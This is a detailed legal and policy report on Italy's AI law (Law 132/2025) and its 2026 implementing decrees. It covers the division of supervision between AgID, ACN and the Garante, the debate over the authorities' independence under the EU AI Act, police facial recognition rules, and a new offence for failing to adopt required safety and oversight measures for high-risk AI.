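# Italy's AI law (Law 132/2025), its implementing decrees, and the division of authority between AgID and ACN

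## What the EU AI Act asks of member states, and how Italy's law was passed (2024 to October 2025)

Law 132/2025 is Italy's national law on artificial intelligence. Parliament gave it final approval on 17 September 2025, and it took effect on 10 October 2025. It sets principles for the use of AI in fields such as health care, work and the courts, and adds new crimes to the penal code. It also names two government agencies as the national AI authorities, the digital administration agency AgID (Agenzia per l'Italia digitale) and the national cybersecurity agency ACN (Agenzia per la cybersicurezza nazionale). Parliament left many of the detailed rules to legislative decrees, which have the force of law and which the government adopts within limits set by Parliament. The government adopted two such decrees in autumn 2026.

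The EU's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, takes precedence over the Italian law and applies directly in every member state. Italy therefore did not need its own statute to bring the European rules into force, but it did have to decide who would enforce them.

### What the AI Act requires

The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) sorts AI systems by the risk of their use. It bans a short list of practices, including social scoring. Companies may sell high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, assess creditworthiness or help the police evaluate evidence, only if they meet requirements such as those on data quality, documentation and human oversight. Some other systems are subject only to transparency duties. For example, a chatbot's provider must make sure that people know they are talking to a machine. Most remaining software, such as spam filters, is subject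 to almost no duties under the Act. A separate chapter covers general-purpose models, the large models on which many other products run. The Commission's AI Office supervises these models, as the European Commission's *Market surveillance authorities under AI Act* explains. National bodies are responsible for most of the remaining enforcement.

Each member state must have at least two kinds of authority, a notifying authority and a market surveillance authority. The notifying authority assesses, designates and monitors notified bodies, the organisations that carry out the outside checks certain high-risk systems must pass before sale. The market surveillance authority oversees systems once they are on the market or in use. It can investigate, order corrections or withdrawals, and demand full access to a provider's documentation and training data. It can demand source code only if it gives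 reasons, needs the code to judge whether the system complies, and has already exhausted other tests or found them insufficient. One market surveillance authority in each country also serves as the single point of contact for the AI Act.

The law firm Clyde & Co, in *Preparing for enforcement* (2025), gave 2 August 2025 as the deadline for setting up these structures. By the same date, governments had to publish their authorities' contact details and send the Commission a first report on the authorities' funding and staff.

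The Act has two rules on independence, which differ greatly in strength. The general one, set out in the European Commission's *Article 70* (a consolidated text of July 2026), requires national authorities to exercise their powers "independently, impartially and without bias", and their members to refrain from anything incompatible with their duties. A state that respects those principles may organise the work as it likes, in one authority or several. The article's wording governs how an authority behaves, but contains no rule on who appoints its head, how long the head's term lasts, or whether the authority may sit under a prime minister's office.

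Article 74(8) is stricter and narrower. It applies to high-risk systems used in law enforcement, in migration, asylum and border control, and in the administration of justice and democratic processes, as well as to biometric systems used for those purposes. For these uses, according to the European Commission's *Article 74*, a member state must designate as market surveillance authority either its data protection authority or another body that meets the conditions in Articles 41 to 44 of Directive 2016/680, the EU's data protection law for the police and criminal courts. Those conditions require the authority to act with complete independence and take no instructions from anybody. Its members must serve terms of at least four years, and the state can dismiss them only for serious misconduct or because they no longer qualify for the post.

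So a government agency might qualify to supervise a hiring tool but not a police one. The Act makes a separate exception for banks and insurers, whose existing financial supervisors normally oversee their AI too. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July 2026, left the independence rules in both articles unchanged. Article 70 took effect in August 2025, but artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 74* gives 2 August 2026 as that article's start date, so Italy had to choose its authorities a year before the stricter rule applied.

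### From bill to law

The Italian government approved its bill in April 2024, and Prime Minister Giorgia Meloni and Justice Minister Carlo Nordio presented it to the Senate on 20 May. The next day, the Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, gave the AI Act its final approval. The EU signed the Act on 13 June and published it on 12 July. The Italian bill spent most of a year in two Senate committees.

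The Senate passed the bill on 20 March 2025. The Chamber of Deputies, the lower house, amended it and approved it on 25 June by 136 votes to 94, with 5 abstentions, according to *DDL sull'intelligenza artificiale* (2025), a briefing by the Partito Democratico, the main opposition party. Both houses must approve the same text, so the bill went back to the Senate, which could discuss only the Chamber's changes before voting on the whole bill. The Senate gave its final approval on 17 September by 77 votes to 55, with 2 abstentions, as Paolo M. Alfieri reported in the daily *Avvenire*. President Sergio Mattarella signed the law on 23 September, and it was published two days later in issue no. 223 of the official journal, the Gazzetta Ufficiale, as *Disposizioni e deleghe al Governo in materia di intelligenza artificiale* (2025). It took effect about ten weeks after the EU deadline, on 10 October,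 a date also given in Technology's Legal Edge's *Italy passes its own law on artificial intelligence* (2025).

The Senato della Repubblica's *Disposizioni e deleghe al Governo in materia di intelligenza artificiale* (2025) shows the first Senate text and the Chamber's version side by side. The Chamber's deletions matter more than most of its additions. The first Senate text had required AI systems for public use to run on servers in Italy, except for military operations abroad, and the Chamber removed that requirement. A much weaker provision remained, which allows public purchasing platforms to favour suppliers that keep strategic data in Italian data centres. In the final debate, Senator Basso of the Partito Democratico complained that the majority had rejected his party's narrower rule, which covered only strategic and sensitive data, because it wanted to protect all data, and had then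 failed to protect even the most essential data (Senato della Repubblica, *Resoconto stenografico*, 2025).

The Chamber also deleted a requirement in the Senate's first version that ethics committees approve researchers' use of health data to build medical AI systems. Researchers must still notify Italy's independent data protection authority, the Garante per la protezione dei dati personali (Garante), and may begin after thirty days if it has not blocked them.

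The Chamber's additions included a committee of ministers, chaired by the prime minister or a delegate, to coordinate the public bodies and foundations active in AI. They also included a clause against unlawful interference in democratic debate and one preserving the powers of AGCOM, the communications regulator, over digital services. The Senate had allowed ACN to enter consortia and companies with foreign partners in general. The Chamber limited these to EU partners and, if this is compatible with the national interest and the prime minister approves, partners from NATO states or countries with an AI cooperation agreement. The Senate's rapporteur made the change on children sound larger than it was. The bill already required parental consent for under-14s to use AI, and the Chamber extended that requirement to the processing of their data.

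Both houses left the choice of AgID and ACN, two government agencies, unchanged. On the last day, Senator Ronzulli of Forza Italia, a governing party, nonetheless told the Senate that the text provided for an independent supervisory body.

### What else the law contains

The law has 28 articles, and much of it concerns people who use AI in their work. Doctors may use it for support, but the decision remains theirs, and patients have a right to know about its use. Employers must inform workers when they use AI. Lawyers, accountants and other professionals may use it only for supporting tasks, human intellectual work must predominate, and they must tell clients which systems they use. Judges keep every decision on the law, the facts and the evidence. In public offices, a human official remains solely responsible for each measure. These rules are in some tension with Article 3(5), under which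 the law creates no new obligations beyond those of the AI Act. That clause refers to duties concerning AI systems and general-purpose models, so it can be read as leaving room for duties on the professions, though for a lawyer, having to inform clients may still be a new obligation in practice. The law does not cover the national security work of the intelligence services, the armed forces, the police and ACN.

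The new deepfake offence carries one to five years in prison. It applies to anyone who causes unjust harm to a person by spreading, without that person's consent, images, video or voices that AI has falsified or altered and that could pass as genuine. Prosecutors normally need a complaint from the victim. The law also raises penalties for market manipulation and for deceiving voters when the offender uses AI. It protects works made with the help of AI if they result from the author's own intellectual labour, and it allows text and data mining by AI within the existing limits of Italian copyright law. Article 23 authorises up to €1 billion of investment in companies working on AI, cybersecurity, quantum technologies and telecommunications.

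A good part of the final debate was about that billion. Senators of the majority presented it as money the government had put in, and Basso replied that the law did not allocate a single euro. He was nearly right about the text, because Article 27 rules out new public spending under the law except for the €300,000 a year that Article 21 gives the foreign ministry in 2025 and 2026 to try out AI in its services. Companies may well receive the billion, but it is existing money, redirected from a venture capital fund that dates from a 2018 law.

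Italy was not the first member state to legislate on AI after the EU regulation, although its law has been called the EU's first national AI law. Denmark's parliament passed an act naming its authorities under the AI Act in May 2025, and that act took effect on the EU deadline of 2 August. Italy was, however, the first to combine sector rules, criminal law, copyright, investment and the choice of authorities in one general statute. Its deepfake offence also had a precedent, although Alberto Barachini, the undersecretary for information and publishing, called it innovative at world level, according to the Italian news agency AGI (2025). France had extended its penal code to AI-generated images and voices of real people in May 2024, with up to two years in prison for spreading them online. Italy's maximum sentence is higher.

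### What Parliament left to the government

The law was broad, but it contained no inspection procedure or scale of fines, which the authorities needed to do their work. The government was to set these rules under powers delegated by Parliament. Article 76 of the Constitution allows such delegation only for defined subjects and a limited time, and requires Parliament to set the principles and criteria the government must follow. The government then writes a legislative decree, which the Constitutional Court can strike down if it exceeds the delegation.

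Article 24 contained two such delegations, each with a deadline of October 2026, twelve months after the law entered into force. The first was for adapting Italian law to the AI Act. It required the government to set up the system of fines and to give the national authorities all the supervisory and sanctioning powers that the Act provides for, including the power to carry out unannounced inspections and to demand information from providers. It also covered AI training in schools, universities and the professions, and the use of AI by the police. Before adopting these decrees, the government had to obtain opinions from parliamentary committees, the conference of the state, regions and local authorities, and the Garante.

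The second delegation deals with unlawful uses of AI. The government was to provide ways of blocking and removing illegal content, create offences for failing to take safety measures where the failure puts lives or state security in concrete danger, and tie criminal liability to the control a person actually had over the system. It was also to help injured people with the burden of proof in civil cases and regulate the use of AI in criminal investigations. The article requires only the opinion of parliamentary committees for these decrees, and the government could proceed without it after sixty days.

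Article 16 adds a third delegation, on the data, algorithms and mathematical methods used to train AI systems. Within the same twelve months, the government was to identify where such training needs legal rules, set out the resulting rights and duties, provide remedies and penalties, and assign disputes to the specialised business courts. The Chamber limited this delegation by adding that, in areas covered by the AI Act, the decrees may not impose obligations beyond those in the Act.

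The law leaves so much to later decrees partly because the government drafted the bill before the final AI Act was out, but more because Italy regularly adapts its law to EU legislation by delegation. Article 24 uses the standing procedure of a 2012 law made for this purpose. That practice is a fair reason for leaving fines and inspections to a decree, since they have to follow the European text closely, but a weaker one for civil liability or policing, where Parliament had more than a year to write its own rules. The delegation on policing is a single line calling for specific rules on police use of AI, with no criteria beyond the general ones in the 2012 law. Basso objected to the delay, which he put at hundreds more days.

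Carrying out Article 24's two delegations must not add to public spending, so the administrations concerned have to manage with the staff and funds they already have. But Article 70 of the AI Act requires Italy to give its authorities "adequate technical, financial and human resources", including enough permanent staff who understand AI, data protection, cybersecurity and fundamental rights. Italy can meet both requirements only if AgID and ACN have spare capacity or can move people from other work. Italy must report to the Commission every two years on whether the resources are adequate.

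## The choice of AgID and ACN, and the dispute over their independence (2024 to 2025)

Article 20 of Law 132/2025 divides most of the supervision of AI in Italy between AgID and ACN, two agencies that answer to the prime minister. While the bill was in Parliament, the data protection authority, the opposition and civil society groups all argued against giving this role to agencies of that kind, but they disagreed about what kind of body should have it.

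### What Article 20 gives to each body

Paragraph 1 names AgID and ACN as the national AI authorities. AgID is responsible for promoting innovation and AI development. It also assesses, accredits and monitors the organisations that check whether AI systems comply with the rules, and sets the procedures for doing so. ACN supervises AI systems, including through inspections and penalties, and promotes AI in relation to cybersecurity. The two agencies set up and run regulatory sandboxes together. They must consult the defence ministry on systems with both civilian and military uses, and the justice ministry on systems for the courts.

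Paragraph 2 assigns the corresponding roles under the AI Act, making AgID the notifying authority and ACN the market surveillance authority and single point of contact. The Bank of Italy, the stock market regulator CONSOB and the insurance supervisor IVASS oversee AI in the financial firms they already supervise. In November 2024, the Senate's committee on EU policies had suggested naming these three, according to the committee opinions in the Senato della Repubblica's *Disposizioni e delega al Governo in materia di intelligenza artificiale* (2025).

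Paragraph 3 requires the two agencies to cooperate with other public bodies and with the independent authorities. It also creates a coordination committee at the prime minister's office, made up of the two agencies' directors general and the head of that office's digital transformation department. The three financial supervisors send senior representatives when the committee discusses their field. The paragraph does not provide for similar participation by the Garante or AGCOM, the communications regulator. It also does not explain how the committee makes decisions, although two Senate committees had asked for at least an outline of its working methods. Bokszczanin-Gołaś (2026), in *Italian Law No. 132/2025 as the First National Implementation Act*, objects that the committee cannot take binding decisions. The obvious place to settle a disagreement between AgID and ACN is therefore the prime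 minister's office, to which both answer.

Under paragraph 4, the Garante keeps its existing powers, and AGCOM keeps its powers as Italy's coordinator for the EU's rules on digital services. Paragraph 5 gives AgID a seat in ACN's cybersecurity unit, which works to prevent and manage cyber crises and also includes the intelligence services.

### How the agencies differ from the Garante

AgID was created in 2012 and ACN in 2021. Both have their own staff and budget, but they exist to carry out government policy. The prime minister, or a minister acting for the prime minister, directs and oversees AgID and appoints its director general after a public call for candidates. An undersecretary at the prime minister's office also approved AgID's budget for 2024 to 2026, as the government told the Senate's budget committee.

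ACN is even closer to the prime minister, who has overall responsibility for cybersecurity policy and appoints and can dismiss the agency's director general after the cabinet discusses the matter. The director general serves for up to four years, renewable for up to four more, and reports directly to the prime minister or to a delegated member of the government. Parliament is told of the appointment in advance but does not vote on it.

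The heads of AgID and ACN have no protection comparable to that of the Garante's four members. Each house of Parliament elects two of the members, and the four choose their own president. They serve a single seven-year term, so they cannot hope for reappointment. EU data protection law protects them against instructions and arbitrary dismissal. The parties choose the members, so politics still affects appointments, but a government that dislikes a decision cannot replace the people who made it.

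### The objections while the bill was pending

The Garante began asking to be named the AI authority before the bill existed. In a February 2024 memorandum on the website of the Camera dei deputati (2024), the lower house, it argued that its appointment would extend its guarantees of independence to AI. It said this would also address an earlier government's concerns about the cost of the AI Act and the time needed to apply it.

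A month later its president, Pasquale Stanzione, wrote to the prime minister and the speakers of both houses. The Garante Privacy's *Segnalazione al Parlamento e al Governo sull'Autorità per l'i.a.* (2024) argues that AI's effect on fundamental rights calls for supervisors with strict guarantees of independence. It adds that most AI systems use personal data and that EU law reserves the supervision of personal data to independent authorities, so the Garante would have to examine those systems even if another authority did too. With a second authority, companies and citizens would face duplicate procedures and conflicts over jurisdiction. The Garante also had experience with automated decisions, which data protection law already covered. It was willing to leave promoting AI and writing secondary rules to the government.

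The letter overstates the role of data protection authorities under Article 74(8) of the AI Act. It quotes the article as reserving sensitive fields such as policing and justice to those authorities, but omits that the final Act also allows another equally independent body. The letter's argument about duplication is stronger, because Article 20 of Law 132/2025 did create the predicted overlap and left the Garante off the committee meant to manage it.

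The government chose AgID and ACN anyway and sent its bill to the Senate in May. The Garante did not adopt its formal opinion on the text, requested by the prime minister's office, until 2 August (*Parere su uno schema di disegno di legge recante disposizioni e deleghe*, 2024).

Three civil society groups, Privacy Network, The Good Lobby and Centro Hermes, proposed a new independent authority instead of the agencies or the Garante. Their *Motivazioni e Caratteristiche dell'Autorità Nazionale per l'Intelligenza Artificiale* (2025) argues that AI raises questions of safety, ethics and economic policy well beyond data protection. A January 2025 addendum, written after the AI Act took effect, would give the new authority the notifying role and make the competition authority, AGCM, responsible for market surveillance. Senators of the Partito Democratico also proposed a new authority in their own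 bill, *Istituzione dell'Autorità nazionale per l'intelligenza artificiale e le neurotecnologie* (Basso, Boccia and colleagues, 2024). According to the three groups, that bill would have shielded the appointment of the authority's leadership from the executive and given the authority control of its own organisation and accounts. Amendments to the government's bill also proposed a dedicated authority for AI and neurotechnologies, but the majority did not adopt one.

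The dispute continued in the Senate's final debate in September 2025. Senator Lombardo of the opposition party Azione asked whether the majority really meant to entrust AI that analyses health data to predict illness to agencies whose leaders the government appoints. He said that if anyone was to have this responsibility, it should be independent authorities. The rapporteur, Senator Rosa, had already pointed out that the bill preserved the powers of the Garante and AGCOM.

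### What the European Commission objected to

Directive 2015/1535 requires member states to notify the Commission of draft technical rules before adopting them. If the Commission thinks a draft conflicts with EU law, it can send a detailed opinion, and a state that ignores one risks infringement proceedings. Italy received such an opinion, C(2024) 7814, in early November 2024.

The Senate's committee on EU policies summarised the Commission's concerns on 27 November. Most were about rules that duplicated or exceeded the AI Act, such as a compulsory "AI" label on generated content and limits on the professions' use of systems that are not high-risk. According to the summary, the Commission also reminded Italy that the authorities must have the same level of independence as Directive 2016/680 requires of data protection authorities in law enforcement, migration and border control, justice and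 democratic processes. *AI Legislation*, by the law firm Hogan Lovells, also lists the independence of the national authorities among the Commission's concerns.

The fields in the summary are almost exactly those of Article 74(8), so the Commission was probably restating that article and taking no position on the agencies' role in the rest of the market. Critics, including the three civil society groups, have read the summary as a judgment against AgID and ACN, though the groups admit that the directive lets governments appoint the heads of independent bodies.

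There is also some doubt about how formal the objection was. Relying on an annex to the lower house's proceedings, Burelli (2025) finds in *Ancora sul "ddl intelligenza artificiale"* that the opinion concerned only two provisions of the bill, on data centres and on the labelling of content. The two accounts are compatible if the Commission objected formally to the technical rules and added remarks on the rest. The verbs in the Senate's summary also suggest this, since the Commission "invites" Italy to change several articles but on independence only "recalls" what the authorities must be.

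Parliament followed the Commission on several other points. It replaced the bill's definition of AI models with the EU's, and dropped the duty to tell patients about the benefits of an AI system and the logic of its decisions. But it did not add a guarantee of independence to the provisions on the authorities. Agrati (2025) found in July that the bill as a whole still did not differ significantly from the government's original.

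### Dependence on the government

A government agency can satisfy the general rule in Article 70 if ministers do not intervene in its individual cases. Bokszczanin-Gołaś argues that the article demands organisational, functional and financial independence, but the article does not list these requirements. The civil society groups read "independent" more broadly, as outside the government's political direction, but if Article 70 already required full institutional independence, the stricter conditions in Article 74(8) would add almost nothing.

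The critics are right about the fields in Article 74(8) of the AI Act, because a director general who reports to the prime minister, and whom the prime minister can dismiss, does not meet the directive's conditions. Yet Article 20 of Law 132/2025 names ACN as market surveillance authority with an exception only for finance, and designates no other body for police, border or court systems. Preserving the Garante's existing powers does not solve this, because the AI Act requires the state to designate an authority. Article 1(2) of the Italian law, which requires it to be interpreted in line with the AI Act, does not solve it either, because interpretation cannot choose between the two kinds of body that the Act allows.

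Even if the choice of agencies is lawful, it creates a practical problem. Bokszczanin-Gołaś notes that ministries and other public offices are large users of AI. When a ministry's system goes wrong, ACN has to investigate part of the same government that can remove its director. Article 20 does not forbid the government from instructing the agencies in individual cases, though it could have included such a ban at no cost.

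### Promoting AI and controlling it

AgID's first task under Article 20 is to promote AI, and its second is to control the bodies that certify it. Its director general, Mario Nobile, favoured a regulatory approach that actively encourages industry to adopt AI, according to an interview reported in *Italy's approach to implementing EU's AI rulebook* (Bertuzzi, 2024). An agency judged on adoption may be lenient with certifiers, especially if there are few of them and companies are waiting for certification.

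This is a fair concern about incentives but a weak legal objection. The AI Act forbids conflicts of interest between a notifying authority and the bodies it assesses, and bars the authority from selling consultancy services. It does not bar the authority from promoting AI, and it provides for national authorities to run sandboxes and advise small companies. AgID also does not inspect products on the market.

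ACN's position is more awkward, though it received less attention in the debate. Besides supervising AI systems, ACN promotes AI for cybersecurity, and Article 18 encourages it to do this through agreements and partnerships with private companies. Article 23 also gives it unpaid representatives on the governing bodies of the venture capital funds through which the state may invest the law's €1 billion. ACN may therefore have to inspect a product from a company that one of those funds partly owns. It could probably satisfy Article 70's rule on incompatible activities by keeping its investment and inspection staff apart, but Law 132/2025 does not require this separation.

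### A security agency supervising civilian AI

Parliament created ACN to protect the country's networks, but much of the harm that the AI Act is meant to prevent has little to do with network security. For example, a hiring tool can unfairly reject women without any security breach. Supervisors also need to understand data protection and fundamental rights, and the Garante had decades of experience in these areas, much more than ACN.

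The other part of this objection concerns secrecy. The national security exemption in Article 6 covers police operations only when they target certain serious crimes, and ACN's cybersecurity and resilience work only when the agency is protecting national security in cyberspace. Exempt work must still respect fundamental rights and constitutional freedoms. A separate regulation is to set out how the law's principles apply to ACN's exempt work.

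Article 6 exempts certain activities rather than whole agencies, so ACN's market surveillance and ordinary policing remain fully subject to the law. The AI Act similarly excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. If ACN or the police also used such a system for something else, it would fall under the EU rules regardless of Article 6. In the final debate, Senator Borghi of Italia Viva complained that the security bodies either would not work on AI or, more worryingly to him, could do so regardless of Parliament's text. The latter is closer to the truth, although the constitutional limits still apply. This complicates the supervision of civilian AI, because ACN both enforces the rules and runs AI activities exempt from them, and the boundary depends on what counts as national security.

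### The case for the agencies

Supporters of the government's choice could point to technical expertise, speed, a single national strategy and the fact that the existing independent authorities lost nothing.

Expertise is a good reason to involve ACN, whose staff can test software and examine how attackers might manipulate it, but a less convincing reason to give the two agencies the whole job without new money. In July 2024 the government assured the Senate's budget committee that both could manage with their existing staff and equipment. It also explained that the apparent surplus in AgID's accounts consisted of earmarked reserves, already fully committed in the 2024 to 2026 budget.

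The August 2025 deadline was a reason not to create a new authority, which would have needed premises, staff and a budget by then. That reason did not apply to the Garante, which already existed, and Italy missed the deadline anyway.

Under Article 19, the prime minister's office draws up the national AI strategy in agreement with AgID and ACN, and uses AgID to monitor how it is carried out. Having the same agencies help write the strategy and enforce the rules may well keep policy consistent, but an agency that finds a serious problem may be criticising a plan it agreed to. Article 20 leaves the independent authorities' powers intact, but that gives them no authority to enforce the AI Act itself.

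### Other member states

Several other governments have also relied on bodies under their own control. Bokszczanin-Gołaś compares Italy with Germany, France and Spain, among others. Germany's draft law gives market surveillance to the Federal Network Agency, which regulates energy and telecommunications and is subject to ministerial oversight. France spreads the work across existing institutions, including its data protection authority, the CNIL, and the economy ministry's consumer protection directorate, with technical support from its cybersecurity agency. Spain created a specialised agency, AESIA, which Bokszczanin-Gołaś says has considerable autonomy over its budget and organisation, though it is attached to the digital ministry.

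Italy is therefore not unusual in using government agencies, but it is the only one of the four to make its cybersecurity agency the general supervisor of the AI market. Law 132/2025 also makes no separate arrangement for the sensitive fields. The German government plans an independent chamber inside the Federal Network Agency for the systems in Article 74(8), and Spain's 2025 draft assigns biometric and border systems to the data protection agency and court systems to the judiciary's governing council. The stricter EU rule did not apply until August 2026, so Italy's omission was not yet a breach when the law took effect, and the government could still correct it in the decrees. The Garante Privacy (2026) gave its opinion on those decrees in July 2026.

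## From delegation to decrees (October 2025 to October 2026)

Law 132/2025 named ACN as market surveillance authority but did not give it an inspection procedure or a scale of fines. It also did not designate a sufficiently independent supervisor for police, border and court systems. The government had until 10 October 2026 to fill both gaps and used two legislative decrees to do so. Decree no. 160/2026 covers police use and liability. Decree no. 179/2026, published two days before the deadline, covers training and the authorities' powers.

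### Eight months without a legislative decree

Some of the law's implementing measures needed only a minister's signature. *Legge 23 settembre 2025, n. 132* (Gazzetta Ufficiale, 2025) gave the labour minister 90 days to set out the membership and working methods of an observatory on AI in the workplace, and the health minister 120 days to regulate the use of personal data in research, including research with AI. Those deadlines fell in January and February 2026.

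A ministerial decree ranks below a statute, so it can organise a committee or settle technical details but cannot create a crime or give ACN the power to fine a company. Those steps required a legislative decree, which the government had not adopted by the end of spring 2026.

The cabinet gave both drafts preliminary approval on 10 June, eight months after the law took effect and four months before the delegation ran out. *Consiglio dei Ministri n. 177 del 10 giugno* (2026), published by the builders' association ANCE, gives the government's account of the meeting. Ministers presented Italy as the first country with a comprehensive national framework for AI and said their approach was in harmony with *Magnifica Humanitas*, an encyclical by Pope Leo XIV. They also said that the decrees completed the AI Act without overlapping it, and that they had kept up a constant dialogue with the European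 Commission. Overlap was a sensitive issue because the Commission had objected to duplication in the original bill.

### Two drafts and four missing opinions

The draft on police use and liability went to Parliament on 24 June as Act 418. *Atto del Governo n. 418* (Governo italiano, 2026) lists the prime minister and the ministers for European affairs, the interior and justice as its sponsors. The draft on the authorities, Act 421, followed on 3 July.

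Act 421 arrived without the opinions of the Garante, AgID, ACN and the Unified Conference, in which the state meets the regions and local authorities. Luca Ciriani, the minister for relations with Parliament, acknowledged this in his covering letter to the president of the Senate, printed with the draft in the Senato della Repubblica's *Schema di decreto legislativo recante adeguamento della normativa nazionale* (2026). He asked the committees to begin anyway, on the grounds that the rules on schools, public administration, health care, work and justice, and on the authorities' powers, needed to take effect as soon as possible. He promised to forward the opinions when they came in.

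The urgency was real, but the government had largely caused it. It had used eight of its twelve months before the first cabinet vote, then took another 23 days to send the text to Parliament. The Garante delivered its opinion only eleven days after Ciriani's letter. The committees had to start examining the division of powers before hearing from the two agencies that would hold most of those powers, or from the authority that had argued for years that it should hold them.

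The Unified Conference (Conferenza Unificata) considered Act 418 in an extraordinary session on 20 July. Its opinion, *Repertorio atti n. 87/CU del 20 luglio 2026* (2026), covers only Titles I and III, which contain the police rules and the transitional and financial provisions. Title II, on crimes and damages, is based on the separate delegation on unlawful uses of AI, which does not require the Conference's opinion.

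The parliamentary committees had little time, because the cabinet took its final vote on 4 August, 41 days after Act 418 reached Parliament and 32 days after Act 421 did. The government could act on crimes and damages without the committees' opinion only after sixty days. That period had not yet passed, so it needed their opinion before the vote.

### The Garante's opinion of 14 July

In 2024 the Garante per la protezione dei dati personali asked to be the national AI authority. Its opinion on Act 421, *Parere su uno schema di decreto legislativo di adeguamento della normativa interna* (2026), does not raise the issue again. It describes the draft as broadly consistent with the AI Act and is favourable, subject to four conditions.

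The tone was probably milder in part because the draft gave the Garante some of what it had wanted. Article 5 made it the market surveillance authority for the sensitive systems in Article 74(8) of the AI Act, such as those for the police and the courts, alongside ACN and the three financial supervisors. The Garante already met the EU's strict conditions on independence, and choosing it corrected the omission in Article 20 of Law 132/2025.

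The four conditions were mostly about making this new role workable. Article 11 of the draft allowed AgID, ACN and the financial supervisors to issue guidelines, recommendations and good practices, but left out the Garante, which asked for the same power in its own field. Without it, a police force seeking guidance on a biometric system might have found some from ACN but none from the Garante, which was responsible for inspecting the system.

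Article 24 of the draft referred the independent authorities to the procedures they already used in their own sectors. To make the procedure for its fines clear, the Garante also asked for an express reference to Article 166 of Italy's data protection code, including the provision on where the money goes.

Its third condition concerned liability. Under Article 43(1) of the AI Act, when a biometric system for the police or the immigration or asylum authorities needs an outside check before use, the market surveillance authority acts as the notified body. The Garante would therefore have to certify some systems and later supervise them in use. Article 31(9) requires notified bodies to carry liability insurance unless the state assumes the liability or is itself directly responsible for the assessment. The Garante asked which arrangement Italy intended to use, which could matter to someone the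 police wrongly arrest because of a system that should have failed its check.

The condition with the firmest basis in EU law was about the regulatory sandbox, where companies test AI under supervision before selling it. Article 26 of the draft put AgID and ACN in charge and did not provide for the Garante's participation, even in projects that use personal data. But Article 57(10) of the AI Act requires member states to involve data protection authorities in such projects.

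The Garante also commented on employment in an observation, which carried less weight than a condition. Article 40 of the draft prohibited employers from hiring people, changing their contracts or dismissing them solely on the basis of automated processing. The Garante suggested extending this prohibition to evaluations that significantly affect the employment relationship. An automated performance rating that decides who gets promoted would be an example.

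The draft ruled out new public spending, and the Garante also complained that its funds were already too small for its many tasks, including the new ones under Article 74(8). It called for a general review of its budget but did not make this a condition, so the government could satisfy all four conditions and still leave the Garante short of staff.

### What changed by 4 August

ANCE's *Consiglio dei Ministri n. 185 del 4 agosto 2026* (2026) contains the government's list of changes to the decree on the authorities. A new article gave the regions and autonomous provinces a role in the activities the decree covers. The government also made changes concerning the Garante and hiring, and updated the text to reflect Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which had amended the AI Act in July.

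The new text spelled out the Garante's powers over AI systems used in law enforcement, migration and asylum, and border control. This may have met the condition on guidelines, at least in part. The list does not mention the other three conditions, on the procedure for fines, liability for certification and the sandbox. It also leaves out courts and democratic processes, which the government had included in June. The omission was probably only shorthand, since *L'attuazione italiana dell'AI Act*, Studio Cataldi's commentary on the published decree, includes justice in the Garante's field.

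On hiring, the government moved in the opposite direction from the Garante's suggestion. Under the revised text, searching for and selecting candidates is not a final hiring decision, even when a candidate does not reach the next stage. An employer may therefore, under this decree, let software reject most applicants as long as a person makes the final choice among the rest. Rejected applicants may still have a claim under Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which restricts fully automated decisions with significant effects on people.

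The other decree caused a bigger political fight. *Riconoscimento facciale e intelligenza artificiale, più garanzie. Tutto il decreto* (Vinciguerra, 2026) describes a warning from Brussels, a week of clashes between two governing parties, Fratelli d'Italia and Forza Italia, and fierce resistance from the opposition. In June, ministers had described a constant dialogue with the Commission, but the warning shows that it had not settled everything.

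The resulting compromise kept the basic scheme for facial recognition and added safeguards. Both a prosecutor and a judge would have to examine its use, the police could not keep a permanent biometric archive, and the Garante would have a stronger role. *Via libera del governo al decreto sul riconoscimento facciale* (il Giornale, 2026) also lists the deletion of images after seven days among the safeguards.

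### Police use under Decree 160/2026

Decree 160 is dated 9 September. It appeared in issue no. 214 of the Gazzetta Ufficiale on 15 September and took effect on 30 September. According to NT+ Diritto's *Intelligenza artificiale, dal 30 settembre nuove regole su responsabilità e riconoscimento facciale* (2026), it has 22 articles. The first of its three titles covers police use of AI, from research and staff training to biometric identification.

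Real-time remote biometric identification means comparing people's faces or other physical features with a database as they pass a camera. The AI Act prohibits the police from doing this in public places except for a few purposes, such as finding missing people, preventing a terrorist attack or locating suspects in serious crimes. Even for those purposes, a member state must first pass a law allowing it. The Italian decree therefore gives the police a power they would not have under the AI Act alone.

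The police may use this power only in cases set by law and with authorisation from a judicial authority. Studio Cataldi's *IA* explains that they may identify or locate people if sufficient evidence links those people to certain crimes identified in EU law. They may also search for fugitives in some cases. The decree bans building biometric databases by collecting data indiscriminately from the web, although the AI Act already prohibited this for facial images.

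Different rules apply to places and events with particular public order needs, which probably include football stadiums. There, the police may link images of faces to the identity data collected with admission tickets. They may use facial recognition only after someone has committed a crime, and the system automatically deletes the data after seven days.

The main criticism came while the decree was still a draft. In *AI Act all'italiana* (2026), Franco Padella, writing for the research centre Centro per la riforma dello Stato, argued that it would give the police advanced tools without effective judicial control. The newspaper Domani, in *«Nessun Grande fratello» Le regole del governo per l’Ia*, was most concerned that police officers could abuse the biometric data or that criminals could infiltrate the databases to get it.

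Interior Minister Matteo Piantedosi answered that there would be no "Big Brother". In its June account, the government argued that the decree regulated two exceptional uses and did not introduce general biometric surveillance. It said that real-time identification would be allowed only for a closed list of purposes, that facial recognition after the event would require both a crime and objective, verifiable evidence, and that a human would still make the decision.

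The August changes answered a good part of Padella's objection, because a prosecutor and a judge now have to examine the use of facial recognition. They do less about the collection of data at events, where a spectator's face may still be linked to their name for a week, even when there is no crime for a judge to assess. The government's answer is convincing for the search, which is targeted, but much less so for the collection, which covers everyone who buys a ticket. Deleting the data after seven days limits the damage from a leak or from abuse by an officer, but does not prevent either during that week.

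### The new offence

The decree's second title adds Article 437-bis to the penal code, next to the existing crime of removing safety devices at work. The new article punishes anyone who fails to adopt the technical safety or human oversight measures required for a high-risk AI system, if this endangers life or safety. The penalty is one to five years in prison, or two to eight if the failure endangers state security. Unlawfully altering a high-risk system carries two to six years, or three to ten if it endangers state security.

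Creating the danger is enough for the offence, even if nobody is hurt. For example, someone who disables the required human oversight of an AI system that controls a gas network could commit the offence even if an engineer notices in time to prevent harm. In June the government presented two limits as protection against criminalising every technical error: the danger must be concrete, and an unintentional failure counts only if it involves gross negligence. The government had to include the first limit because Parliament had required it in the delegation.

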